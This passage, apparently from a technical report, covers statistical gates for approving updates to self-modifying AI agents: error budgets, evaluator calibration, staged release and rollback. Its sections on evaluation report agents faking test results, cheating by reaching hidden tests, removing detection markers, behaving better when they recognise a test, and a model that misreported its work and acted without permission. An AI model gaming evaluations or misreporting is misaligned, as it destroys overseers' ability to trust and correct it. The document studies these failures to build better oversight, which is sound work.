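In Feng and colleagues' first simulation, each proposal is 2.5 points worse than the current version on one score and 1.25 points better on the other, and the score that gets worse alternates from one proposal to the next. Every update is acceptable compared with the previous version, but after two updates both scores are 1.25 points lower. In the second simulation, the proposals improve for fifteen rounds and then alternate between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. They ran each simulation 50 times. The table gives specificity at the end; sensitivity was within half a point of it.

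| Each candidate must pass against | Declining proposals (start: 78.7%) | Rising and falling proposals (start: 69.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| The last approved version | 71.9% | 80.1% |
| The first version | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| Every version approved so far | 78.1% | 79.9% |

Comparing each proposal with the last approved version let the software lose about 7 points on both scores in the first simulation. Comparing with the first version prevented that loss. But in the second simulation, that policy approved 43 versions on average, including many that lost earlier gains, because once the software had improved, almost any version was better than the original. Only comparing with every approved version worked in both simulations.

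Comparing a candidate with this many versions needs no extra correction, because the candidate has to pass every comparison. Each comparison can therefore use the full error level, as with protected dimensions. Feng and colleagues run the comparisons in order, from the oldest version to the newest, and stop at the first failure. This policy is slower to approve good updates. In a simulation where every proposal was 4 points better than the last approved version, the software's average specificity over the whole period was 75.3%, compared with 77.0% when candidates had to beat only the last approved version and 79.0% when every update was approved immediately.

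### Replacing the reference version

Lonkar's EGE compromises by using a fixed reference only for protected dimensions. This stops the slow decline, but it has the weakness that Feng and colleagues' second simulation exposed. If the reference refuses 90% of harmful requests and an accepted change raises this to 97%, a 3-point margin still lets a later candidate pass at 87%.

The team therefore needs to move the reference forward from time to time. The test that a new reference must pass against the old one, with tolerance $\rho_k$, is what Lonkar calls a bridge test. It uses fresh data and takes its own share of the error budget, from the same running count as the candidates. The bound on total loss then follows by addition. If $A_0, \dots, A_K$ are the successive references and $Q$ is the true score on a protected dimension, then for any version $A$ in use

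$$Q(A) - Q(A_0) = \big[Q(A) - Q(A_K)\big] + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big[Q(A_{k+1}) - Q(A_k)\big] \;\ge\; -\Big(\epsilon + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \rho_k\Big).$$

The intermediate references cancel, which leaves one margin and one tolerance per replacement.

Suppose the first reference refuses 98% of harmful requests, the margin is 3 points, and the team accepts 40 changes. If the team replaces the reference after the tenth, twentieth and thirtieth changes, with a tolerance of 1 point each time, the refusal rate can't fall below $98 - 3 - (3 \times 1) = 92\%$. If it never replaced the reference, the floor would be 95%. If it compared each candidate only with the incumbent, there would be no useful floor. These floors assume that the bounds are correct and that the metric and the mix of requests don't change.

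Bridge tests need more data than ordinary ones because their tolerances are smaller. For a bridge test that is twentieth in the count and covers four dimensions, Hoeffding's bound requires about 230,000 pairs to reduce the uncertainty to 1 point. If the two references disagree on only 2% of requests, the normal approximation requires about 3,700 pairs. A team that wants to move its reference every few weeks will probably have to accept the approximation.

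### Changes that fail only in combination

All these guarantees apply to versions of the agent that were tested as a whole, so they don't cover a version made by merging changes that passed separate tests, as Self-Harness does.

Two changes might each add 40 seconds to a task that has a minute to spare. Either one is harmless, and together they push the agent over its time limit. Loss of redundant safeguards, the subject of *Masked Erosion*, is harder to notice. Suppose the agent tries to overwrite a user's file in one task out of a hundred, and two independent checks each miss one attempt in a hundred. In a test of 3,000 tasks, the expected number of overwritten files is:

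| Checks in place | Overwritten files expected in 3,000 tasks |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.003 |
| Either one alone | 0.3 |
| Neither | 30 |

One proposal removes the first check to save money, and another removes the second. Tested separately against the same incumbent, each will most likely show no overwritten files, because the other check is still in place. With both installed, the agent overwrites a file in every hundred tasks. This doesn't count against the error budget, because both test results were correct for the versions tested, though the team never used either version.

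To prevent this, Wu and colleagues allow a change only if the incumbent is still the version the candidate was tested against. If another change has gone in meanwhile, the team has to rebuild the candidate on the new incumbent and test it again, which uses another share of the budget. In this example, the gate would then detect about 30 overwritten files when the second proposal arrived and reject the proposal.

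Testing in sequence doesn't catch the first removal, though. That removal raises the rate of overwritten files from one in a million tasks to one in ten thousand, and 3,000 test tasks are too few to distinguish these rates. Using a fixed reference fails for the same reason. Catching the removal requires the test described earlier, which switches off each safeguard in turn.

### Why a gate accepts less over time

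Shrinking error levels make later tests harder to pass. Suppose a candidate would pass the first test 90% of the time. Under the schedule $0.05/[k(k+1)]$, with the normal approximation, an equally good candidate has these prospects later in the series:

| Test number | Error level | Chance of passing with the same number of tasks | Tasks needed to restore 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 90% | 1× |
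| 10 | 0.00045 | 47% | 2.0× |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 12% | 3.1× |
| 1,000 | 0.00000005 | 2% | 4.2× |

If a team never increases its test size, its gate will eventually accept almost no proposals. The increase needed to prevent this is modest, since the hundredth test needs about three times as many tasks as the first. The bigger difficulty in a long series is that true gains also tend to shrink as the agent improves, and detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many tasks.

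A better test recovers only some of the lost power. Wu and colleagues calculated how often their betting test accepts a candidate with a true gain of 10 points, given at most 512 observations, each a win or a loss. It accepts the candidate 28.7% of the time at the 5% level and 4.6% of the time at the tenth test's level. Spreading the stake over six fractions lowers the 4.6% to 1.7%. With that much data, no test could accept the candidate more than 14.6% of the time at the tenth test's level.

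They also prove that if the evidence from each test is bounded, the gate will accept only a finite number of changes. With 512 observations per test, their upper bound on that number is $2^{512}$ times the error budget, which is far too large to predict when the gate will stop accepting changes.

Feng and colleagues keep the error budget from running out by no longer counting old tests against it. Their policy limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 within any window of 15 rounds. Over 150 rounds this could permit about two bad approvals, which is a much weaker guarantee than a 5% limit on the chance of ever making one. A second policy gives the developer extra error allowance for each version that proves superior to the last benchmark. The allowance doesn't grow with every approval, because a developer could then increase it by switching back and forth between two equally good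 versions. Feng and colleagues conclude that no fully automatic policy of this kind offers both permanent error control and quick approval of good changes. They suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years and that the automatic policy handle updates in between.

Cai and colleagues' Two-Gate rule can stop accepting changes for a different reason, which would apply even to the first proposal. The rule treats the whole tolerated change on retained tasks as if it were a loss, so a candidate has to gain more than that on the tasks the incumbent fails. A very good agent has too little left to gain. If $J$ is the incumbent's expected reward, $Z$ its failure rate, $\delta$ the tolerated change and $\varepsilon_\Sigma$ the total evaluation error, the rule can accept something only while

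$$J < 1 - (1 - Z)\,\delta - \varepsilon_\Sigma.$$

With a failure rate of 0.1, a tolerated change of 0.05 and a total evaluation error of 0.05, the right-hand side is $1 - 0.045 - 0.05 = 0.905$. At an expected reward of 0.905, a candidate can gain at most 0.095, but the rule accepts only gains above 0.095. The rule therefore rejects every candidate, even one that fixes all the remaining failures and breaks nothing.

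The incumbent in the running example resolves 60% of its tasks, well below this ceiling. A team whose agent does get close can raise the ceiling by reducing both the tolerated change and the evaluation error. Reducing both to 0.02 moves the ceiling for a pass-or-fail agent from a success rate of about 90.5% to about 96%. But cutting the error that far takes about six times as many test tasks, and the tighter tolerance will exclude some candidates that would have been improvements overall. Cai and colleagues prefer to switch to their Measured-margin rule, which subtracts each candidate's measured loss and can therefore accept changes above the ceiling. The possible gains still shrink as the agent approaches a perfect score, so each test needs more and more tasks to detect them.

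## When the candidate can influence its own evaluation

The error rates in the last two sections hold only if the evaluator measures what it is supposed to measure, and a candidate can interfere with that in at least three ways. Suppose a language model in the running example decides from the agent's final report whether the task is resolved. The new planning prompt may lead the agent to write longer reports, which this judge model happens to pass more often. The agent may recognise that it is being tested and take more care than it would for a real user. Or the rewritten editing tool may be able to write to the folder that holds the tests.

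In each case the score rises without the agent becoming more useful, and running more tasks only makes the wrong score more precise. The cases need different remedies. A team can correct for a biased judge by comparing it with a better one, but this doesn't help with an agent that behaves well only in tests, because both judges see the same good behaviour. If the agent can edit the tests, no score from them can be trusted.

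### An evaluator that favours the candidate

EGE, the gate Lonkar proposes, deals with a biased evaluator by calibrating it against a second, trusted way of scoring, which he calls the reference procedure. This might be a deterministic test or a panel of people following a written protocol. It is usually too slow or expensive for everyday scoring, so the gate uses it only to measure how far off the working evaluator is.

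For a given task, let $E$ be the candidate's score minus the incumbent's according to the working evaluator, and $R$ the same difference according to the reference procedure. Their discrepancy is $W = E - R$. Write $\mu_E$, $\Delta$ and $b$ for the true averages of $E$, $R$ and $W$. Then

$$\Delta = \mu_E - b.$$

$\Delta$ is the gain the team cares about, and $b$ is how much more the evaluator overrates the candidate than the incumbent. A judge that overrates both versions by 4 points has $b = 0$, because the error cancels in the comparison. If a judge instead overrates the candidate by 7 points and the incumbent by 4, then $b$ is 3 points, and a measured gain of 5 points means a true gain of 2.

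The gate already has a lower bound $L_E$ on $\mu_E$, from Hoeffding's inequality. To get a lower bound on $\Delta$, it also needs an upper bound on $b$. It draws $m$ separate tasks, has both evaluators score both versions on each, and averages the discrepancies to get $\bar W$. With scores between 0 and 1, $W$ lies between −2 and 2, an interval twice as wide as the one for $E$, so Hoeffding's inequality becomes

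$$\Pr(b - \bar W \ge u) \le e^{-mu^2/8}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to a permitted error $c$ and solving for $u$ gives

$$U_b = \bar W + \sqrt{\frac{8\ln(1/c)}{m}}, \qquad L = L_E - U_b.$$

If both bounds hold, then $L \le \mu_E - b = \Delta$, so $L$ is a valid lower bound on the real gain. This bound fails with probability at most $e + c$, where $e$ is the error allowed for $L_E$. EGE therefore sets aside half of its error budget for calibration.

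Lonkar wants a new calibration sample for every candidate, because an update can change the agent's style, which can change the judge's bias. For example, a judge that scores short reports fairly may be biased when it scores long ones.

### The calibration experiment

Lonkar tested calibration on simulated series of ten candidates, and has not tried it on a real agent. Each candidate was beneficial or harmful with equal probability. A beneficial one had a true gain of 0.25 on the primary dimension, a harmful one a true loss of 0.10, and the gate required a gain of at least 0.05. Neither kind changed the protected dimension. With 5,000 tasks in each sample, 3,000 series per row gave:

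| Bias towards the candidate | Series with a harmful acceptance, no calibration | Series with a harmful acceptance, calibrated | Beneficial candidates accepted, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 52.6% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 76.2% |
| 0.25 | 2,997 | 0 | 65.7% |

A bias of 0.10 did no damage because it only cancelled the loss. A harmful candidate appeared to gain $-0.10 + 0.10 = 0$, below the required 0.05. With a bias of 0.25, it appeared to gain 0.15 and passed easily. About one series in 1,024, or roughly three in 3,000, has no harmful candidate, so the uncalibrated gate failed in practically every series that contained one.

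Larger samples can make an uncalibrated gate worse. With a bias of 0.18, a harmful candidate would appear to gain 0.08. On 5,000 tasks, the first test in a series requires an observed gain of about 0.094, so this candidate would usually fail. On 80,000 tasks, the required gain drops to about 0.061, and the candidate would nearly always pass.

The uncalibrated gate accepted every beneficial candidate, so calibration reduced power somewhat, though the loss disappeared when Lonkar raised both samples to 20,000. The power figures in the table are odd, because calibration subtracts the bias and power should therefore hardly depend on the bias. The stated design implies power near two thirds in all three rows. With about 15,000 beneficial candidates per row, the differences are too large to be chance, and Lonkar doesn't explain them. The power figures therefore deserve less trust than the counts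 of harmful acceptances.

Calibration also fails if the calibration tasks are unlike the test tasks. In a further run, Lonkar set the bias at 0.25 on the test tasks and only 0.05 on the calibration tasks, with 100,000 of each. The gate accepted a harmful candidate in all 3,000 series, because $-0.10 + 0.25 - 0.05 = 0.10$ is still above the threshold. A team could make this mistake by having people check only short reports when long ones mislead the judge.

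With Hoeffding's bound, calibrating the working evaluator never takes fewer reference scores than testing with the reference procedure directly. At the error level of 0.0038 used earlier, getting the calibration radius down to 5 points takes about 17,800 pairs, and the reference procedure has to score every one. If the team used those reference scores directly and ignored the working evaluator, it would need only about 4,460 pairs for the same radius.

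Calibration starts to reduce the number of reference-scored tasks needed when the bound accounts for how often the two evaluators agree. Suppose they differ by one point of score on 4% of paired tasks, while the two versions of the agent differ by one point on 13%. By the normal approximation, estimating the bias then takes about a third as many reference-scored tasks as measuring the gain directly. The working evaluator scores the rest, which saves money if human review is the main expense.

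### A candidate that behaves differently in a test

An agent can give an evaluator false evidence without knowing it is being tested. *Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that when its context grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and its output as plain text without running anything. In one case it listed six passing tests and explained what each had verified, though none had run. An evaluator that relied on the agent's own account would have counted this as a success.

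A more capable agent can look for flaws in the test itself. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) presents as the company's new flagship. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, by which METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. Sometimes it got at hidden tests or at the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness, and the estimate depends almost entirely on how to score it:

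| How METR scores a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, and METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

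The same choice can reverse a gate's decision. In the running example, the candidate resolved 130 of 200 tasks and the incumbent 120. Suppose 15 of the candidate's 130 successes came from cheating, and the incumbent had honestly solved 5 of those 15 tasks. Counting the cheating as success leaves the candidate 5 points ahead. Leaving out the 15 tasks makes the two versions equal, at 115 of 185 each. Counting it as failure puts the candidate 2.5 points behind.

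The team should therefore set the scoring rule before testing. Counting cheating as failure is the sensible default for a gate. The rate of cheating can also be a protected dimension of its own, since an agent that cheats on tests may also take forbidden shortcuts for users. For judging measurement validity, NIST, the US standards agency, recommends defining cheating broadly, as any solution that violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or understood what the evaluator wanted.

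Preventing cheating is better than having to score it. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026), several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote their own harnesses. In the evaluations, every task description forbade looking up published solutions or evaluation files, and the reference answers and grading tests entered the environment only after the agent had finished. A script then scanned every log for suspicious behaviour, and other agents checked whatever it flagged. Xu reported no confirmed cases of cheating.

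This contrasts sharply with METR's experience of the same model, and withholding the answers is probably part of the reason. METR also thinks that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats. But METR and Xu used different tasks and detection methods, and Xu's checks could have missed some cases.

An agent can recognise a test and behave better during it even when the answers are withheld. This is a practical concern because METR saw "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol, although its post gives no figure for how often this changed the model's behaviour.

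A little arithmetic shows how much difference it could make. Suppose a candidate breaks a rule on a fraction $v$ of the tasks it takes to be real, and never on tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises a fraction $q$ of the test tasks, the evaluator measures a violation rate of $(1-q)v$. With no violation in 3,000 independent test runs, the measured rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, so $v$ could be as high as $0.001/(1-q)$:

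| Share of tests the candidate recognises | Upper bound on violations in real use |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 10% |
| 100% | No bound |

The team doesn't know $q$. It can make $q$ smaller by building tests from real work and removing obvious signs of a test, such as placeholder names. It can also compare results on the same tasks with and without these signs. A difference would show that the candidate responds to them, but finding no difference would rule out a response only to the signs the team thought to test.

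METR finds GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because it suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also detect something worse. A future model that misbehaved much less might be better behaved, or it might have learned to avoid detection, and this uncertainty matters for a long series of proposals. Among other practices, METR credits OpenAI with not training the model against its chain of thought (its written reasoning), since doing so could teach it to hide its intentions.

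Whoever runs a gate faces the same choice about feedback. If they tell the proposer which log line led to a refusal, the next candidate may fix the behaviour or only remove the line. Withholding at least one monitor's findings from the proposer keeps those findings useful as evidence, but gives the proposer less to learn from.

### A change that reaches the evaluator

In response to the false test reports, the researchers ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 150 rounds to try to eliminate them. They inserted markers wherever the agent really used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call without making one. An agent's score on each task depended first on having no such imitations in its logs, and then on using tools in every call to the model.

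Some agents improved, including one that scored 1.67 out of 2 and somewhat reduced the false claims. But the technology news site The Decoder reports that in other cases the system removed the markers the detector looked for, so the detector found nothing.

The researchers had hidden the checking functions, and found that this kind of gaming was more frequent when the functions were visible. Hiding them wasn't enough, because they relied on evidence from code that the agent could edit. Xu's system avoids this weakness because a fixed program outside the harness executes the commands and records the run, though the agent may rewrite the whole harness.

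Wu and colleagues apply the same principle to the whole gate. They define a protected verification layer that no candidate may rewrite or bypass. It has four parts, and each supports a different step in the guarantee of their Statistical Gödel Machine:

| If a candidate could change | What would go wrong |
|---|---|
| The evaluator | The certificate would describe a different score from the one the team chose |
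| Access to the confirmation data | The proposer could build a candidate on the very tasks that test it |
| The code that computes the certificate | Useless candidates could pass more often than the stated error level |
| The budget records | The error levels could add up to more than the budget |

A candidate that can change the budget records could exceed the budget by resetting the test count. Under the schedule $0.05/[k(k+1)]$, the first ten tests use about 4.5 points of the 5-point budget. If the candidate reset the count after every ten tests, the shares over a hundred tests would add up to about 45 points.

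The gate can't protect these parts by testing changes to them as usual. An evaluator that gives everything full marks will also give them to the candidate that installed it. Under the old evaluator, the same edit may look harmless because it shows no effect on task success. Wu and colleagues therefore require a separate argument that the new rule is valid before anyone changes the layer, and a certificate issued under the old rule doesn't authorise the change.

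### Repairing a faulty evaluator

Evaluators have bugs, so a rule that nobody may ever change them would be too strict. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes HASE, a system in which the model may repair evaluators under supervision. A single small model, Qwen3-8B, learns both to solve tasks and to edit parts of its harness.

HASE keeps the edits to prompts, memory and retrieval that do best in validation. Edits to the evaluator have to meet a different standard, which depends on having two evaluators. The local evaluator is editable and supplies the score during training. The real-world evaluator is fixed, and Luo and colleagues assume its score is correct.

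1. The model trains against the local evaluator for a while.
2. HASE submits selected solutions to the real-world evaluator.
3. If the two scores disagree, the solution joins a list of mismatches.
4. The model may now earn a reward for repairing the local evaluator, in proportion to how much the repair improves agreement on that list.
5. HASE accepts a repair only if it fixes more of the mismatches and preserves the cases that the evaluator already handled correctly.

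With no mismatch on record, editing the evaluator earns nothing, so the model can't gain by making the local evaluator more lenient.

In one experiment, the model had to pack circles into a square. The initial evaluator didn't check whether circles overlapped or stuck out of the square, and the model soon had a solution that scored 35.46 locally but 0 on the real-world evaluator. After the first repair added both checks, the two scores agreed at 2.607. Then the model found that the repaired evaluator tolerated overlaps of up to $10^{-8}$, when the task allowed only $10^{-12}$. Another mismatch led to another repair, and the final packing scored 2.636, matching the best result from Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve.

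Much the same thing happened with a second geometry problem, placing 11 points in a triangle. The model put points outside the triangle and scored 0.027 locally, though its actual score was 0. It then added the missing check. After more training it reached a valid score of 0.036, higher than the 0.027 it had got by cheating.

These results are encouraging, but the setting is unusually favourable because a short program can check a packing exactly. No such check exists for whether a coding agent should have refused a request. HASE also finds a bug only after a solution has exploited it and reached the real-world evaluator. As Luo and colleagues acknowledge, agreement on the mismatches seen so far doesn't guarantee agreement on future solutions. They kept the evaluator fixed in their finance experiments and consider some financial evaluators too complex or risky to repair automatically.

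The condition on step 5 is the useful part for a gate. An agent may well be the first to notice that a test is wrong, and it can submit a repair along with the cases that show the fault. Someone outside the loop then has to confirm the correct scores for those cases. Scores from before and after the repair aren't comparable, so if the team adopts the repaired evaluator, it should rescore the incumbent and the reference version.

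### Why no automatic gate is right about every candidate

Protecting the gate's code doesn't stop a candidate from predicting the gate's decision. Moser and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, this alone defeats any fully automatic gate. In their model an agent is a program, and its true score is as simple as possible:

$$J(p) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if program } p \text{, given the input 0, stops and outputs 1,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

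The gate is a program $V$ that reads the incumbent $p$ and the candidate $q$, always stops, and outputs 1 to accept or 0 to refuse. It is sound if it accepts only real improvements, meaning candidates with $J(q) > J(p)$, and complete if it accepts all of them. By the theorem, no gate is both sound and complete for all programs. The proof constructs a candidate that is a real improvement only if the gate refuses it.

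1. Suppose a sound and complete gate $V$ exists. Take an incumbent $p$ that outputs 0, so $J(p) = 0$.
2. For any program $e$, it is easy to write another program, $f(e)$, which computes $V(p, e)$ and then outputs 0 if the answer is "accept" and 1 if it is "refuse".
3. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about self-referring programs, some program $q$ behaves exactly like $f(q)$. So $q$ works out what the gate will decide about $q$ itself.
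4. If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ outputs 0 and is no better than the incumbent. The gate is not sound.
5. If the gate refuses $q$, then $q$ outputs 1 and is a real improvement. The gate is not complete.

Either way there is a contradiction, so no such gate exists. The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as one achievable behaviour scores higher than another.

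Several natural ways around the theorem also fail. The gate could search a list of proposals for one improvement instead of judging every candidate, but if the list consists of the candidate above followed by endless copies of the incumbent, the gate still has to judge that candidate. The gate could also flip coins and aim to be right at least two thirds of the time on every candidate. But a deterministic program could then work through every possible sequence of flips and take the majority decision. That program would always be right, which the theorem rules out.

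Keeping the gate secret makes the bad candidate harder to find but doesn't remove it. The proposer can also learn to predict a secret gate's decisions by querying it, watching which proposals it accepts, or reading the reviewers' comments.

### Where the guarantees return

The theorem depends on programs having no limit on their running time. Moser and colleagues show that the guarantees hold again if the gate sets in advance a limit of $T$ steps for a candidate to produce its answer, a limit of $B$ proposals, and a time limit for generating each proposal. $J_T(p)$ replaces the true score and is 1 only if the program outputs 1 within $T$ steps. The gate runs the incumbent and each proposal for up to $T$ steps and returns the first proposal that scores higher than the incumbent. If the list contains an improvement by this measure, the gate finds one, and it never returns a proposal that is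 not an improvement.

The self-referring candidate fails here because it runs out of time. To learn the gate's decision, it would have to run the gate, which includes running the candidate for $T$ steps. In the running example, where each task has a one-hour limit, testing two versions on 200 tasks could take 400 hours. A candidate that tried to repeat the whole test within a single task would time out and score zero.

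The restored guarantee covers only the bounded score, which can rise while the true score falls, as in the chain of ever-faster agents described earlier. The guarantee also assumes that the gate can compute the score exactly. Moser and colleagues extend it to agents that interact with an environment, provided the possible actions and observations are finite and every probability is a known fraction. The gate then has to follow every possible course of events, and a 50-step task with ten possible observations per step can unfold in up to $10^{50}$ ways. A real gate has to sample, so it again needs the error levels and budgets from the earlier sections.

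Those statistical gates don't contradict the theorem. The Statistical Gödel Machine limits false acceptances but doesn't guarantee how many improvements it will accept, so it doesn't guarantee completeness. Giving up completeness often does little harm. A team that refuses any candidate that contains or calls the gate loses only an occasional improvement of a kind it is unlikely to want. Moser and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't rule out self-improvement or useful gates for restricted settings. It also gives no estimate of how often a real proposer would produce a candidate that defeats the gate.

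A more realistic agent could also behave well until the gate accepts it and badly afterwards, as the theorem's candidate does. It wouldn't need to simulate anything, because it could infer from handling real customers that it had been accepted. Time limits don't help against this agent, because Moser and colleagues' bounded guarantee covers only behaviour on the inputs the gate tested, and real work involves different ones.

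The theorem also applies only to gates that are computer programs. It does not cover gates that consult a person, who may or may not decide any better.

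## Approving, releasing in stages and undoing a change

Offline tests show how a candidate does on a collected set of tasks in a test environment. Real users bring other tasks, and an agent with live tools can do damage that the tests didn't measure. In EGE, Lonkar therefore puts a frozen candidate that meets the statistical requirements and the hard constraints into a canary, a limited live release. The candidate becomes the incumbent only if the canary meets criteria the team wrote down beforehand.

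### Who decides, and what they record

Software can approve a small change by itself, but a large one needs a named person with the authority to refuse it. Lonkar's risk tiers, which the team assigns before evaluation, settle how wide and how long the limited release is, who approves it and who may undo it. He gives examples of changes for three tiers and leaves the rest to each organisation. A team might complete the scheme like this:

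| Tier | Lonkar's examples | What a team might require |
|---|---|---|
| Low | New wording, or a different order of preference when retrieving documents | The gate approves, then 10% of tasks for two days |
| Medium | Changes to memory retrieval, task routing or multi-step workflows | One engineer approves, then 5% of tasks for two weeks |
| High | Access to sensitive data, external actions, financial workflows or safety controls | Two people approve, one from outside the team, and the agent asks before each consequential action |

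The package in the running example belongs in at least the medium tier. Its planning prompt might count as a wording change, but the low tier applies only when tool interfaces stay the same, and the package includes a rewritten editing tool.

Advising and deciding can be separate jobs. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which governs the release of its most capable models, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the leaders. People can then see when leaders overrule their experts, provided someone records both the advice and the decision.

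For the limited release, Lonkar wants a record of the hashes of both versions, the start and end times, the number of tasks, the scores, any alerts, the reason for any rollback, and how the team repaired any damage. A full approval record would add the tier, the offline result against each margin, the approver's name, and every objection and the reply to it.

### Shadow runs and limited release

In a shadow run, the candidate works on copies of real tasks and its actions have no effect. The team sees the real mix of tasks, and the paired comparison still works because the incumbent attempts the same ones. This suits a coding agent, since the candidate can edit a copy of the repository and the team can discard the patch, but it works badly for a customer-service agent because after the first reply the customer is answering the incumbent's message, not the candidate's.

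In a limited release, the candidate does real work for a small share of users, so the team can see how people react and how the agent performs under load. But each task goes to only one version, so the comparison is no longer paired. With the running example's figures (60% against 65%, and disagreement on 13% of tasks), an unpaired comparison needs about 3.7 times as many tasks per version for the same precision. A limited release is therefore an inefficient way to confirm a small gain, and is mainly useful for catching problems.

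Suppose the agent handles 10,000 tasks a day and the candidate does serious harm once in every 1,000 tasks. The harm has a 95% chance of occurring at least once in the first 3,000 tasks, whether those take 30 days at 1% of traffic or three days at 10%. A smaller share reduces the harm done before anyone reacts. If the team takes two days to notice the first harm and stop the release, the candidate does on average about 0.2 further harms at 1% of traffic, 2 at 10%, and 20 at full traffic. A team that is slow to notice harm should therefore start with a smaller share.

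A limited release also gives some protection against a candidate that behaves well only until it is accepted. Serving 1% of real customers is hard to distinguish from serving all of them, so such a candidate may start misbehaving while few people are exposed, though its misbehavior could also start only after the limited release ends.

Besides the share of traffic, Lonkar lists other things a team can limit to reduce exposure: users, tools, the number of tool calls, kinds of data, running time and budget. For an agent that changes records or triggers outside workflows, he suggests that a shadow run or approval of each action may be more appropriate than live execution. If the team checks the results every day, it is testing repeatedly, so it needs a test that stays valid however often it checks, like the betting test described earlier, or a fixed limit such as "stop at the first deleted file".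 The team also has to decide who may stop the release.

The candidate must stay frozen during this period, which is difficult for an agent that takes notes as it works, because its notes change how it behaves. Lonkar proposes either treating each resulting version as a new candidate or justifying the learning process separately.

OpenAI uses stages of this kind for whole models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three: training and testing in isolated environments, use by employees, and release to the public. A safety review precedes each move to the next stage. During training, when the company is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. As access widens, it relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system.

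### What rollback restores

Rollback restores the previous version. For a reworded prompt, this means restoring one file, but most agents depend on more than that. Lonkar's recovery package also covers the versions of tools and interfaces, the settings that route traffic, the format of the agent's memory and the steps for converting data back. He wants the team to test the procedure before it is needed.

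Memory is the hardest part to restore well. If the candidate has been taking notes for two weeks, restoring an old snapshot deletes everything useful it learned about its users in that time. If the notes are kept, the incumbent will read them, and notes alone can change an agent's behaviour. In Shao and colleagues' study, they led a coding agent to stop refusing almost half of the harmful requests.

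A faulty change is even harder to undo when the fault is found late. If the team has accepted three more changes by then, going back to the version before the fault discards all three. Removing only the faulty change produces an untested combination, which makes it a new candidate. The faulty version may also have written the later proposals, so someone should review those again.

Rolling back a change does not reverse what the agent has already done in the outside world. A refund can make up for a wrong charge (Lonkar calls such steps compensating transactions), but nothing can make up for sending customer data to a stranger. Lonkar therefore wants the team to identify irreversible actions before switching on the candidate, and to put stricter controls on them.

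### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. People made this update, not an agent, but few approvals of a change to an AI system are as well documented. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company approved the update.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

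Before the launch, the offline evaluations looked generally good, including those that tested behaviour, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that it "felt" slightly off. They hadn't named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. None of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the scores and the testers' impressions, and it went with the scores and launched the model.

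The A/B test was a limited release, and it favoured the faulty version. One reason may be that thumbs-up ratings were both a reward in training and a measure in the A/B test, so a model that had learned to win approval would score well. OpenAI had also evaluated the combined model, as the earlier section on merged changes recommends, but this didn't help because the evaluation didn't measure the relevant dimension.

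The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the fault was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model reads before each conversation) to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The rollback restored an earlier model for them but couldn't undo any advice the update had already given.

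OpenAI now treats behavioural faults such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B test looks good and the only evidence of a fault is a rough measurement or testers' impressions. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes offer an early version to volunteers. It also promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations.

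OpenAI calls the launch the wrong decision, and in hindsight it was. But the post-mortem doesn't report how many earlier updates felt slightly off to some tester and turned out fine, and blocking every update that felt off might leave very little to release. Rather than launch or reject the update, OpenAI could have delayed it for a few days to test the concern, for example by presenting both versions with users' mistaken beliefs and counting how often each agreed.

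### GPT-6.1 Astra and safety cases for training

Seventeen months later, OpenAI faced a similar choice and decided the other way, cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report on the reasons. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

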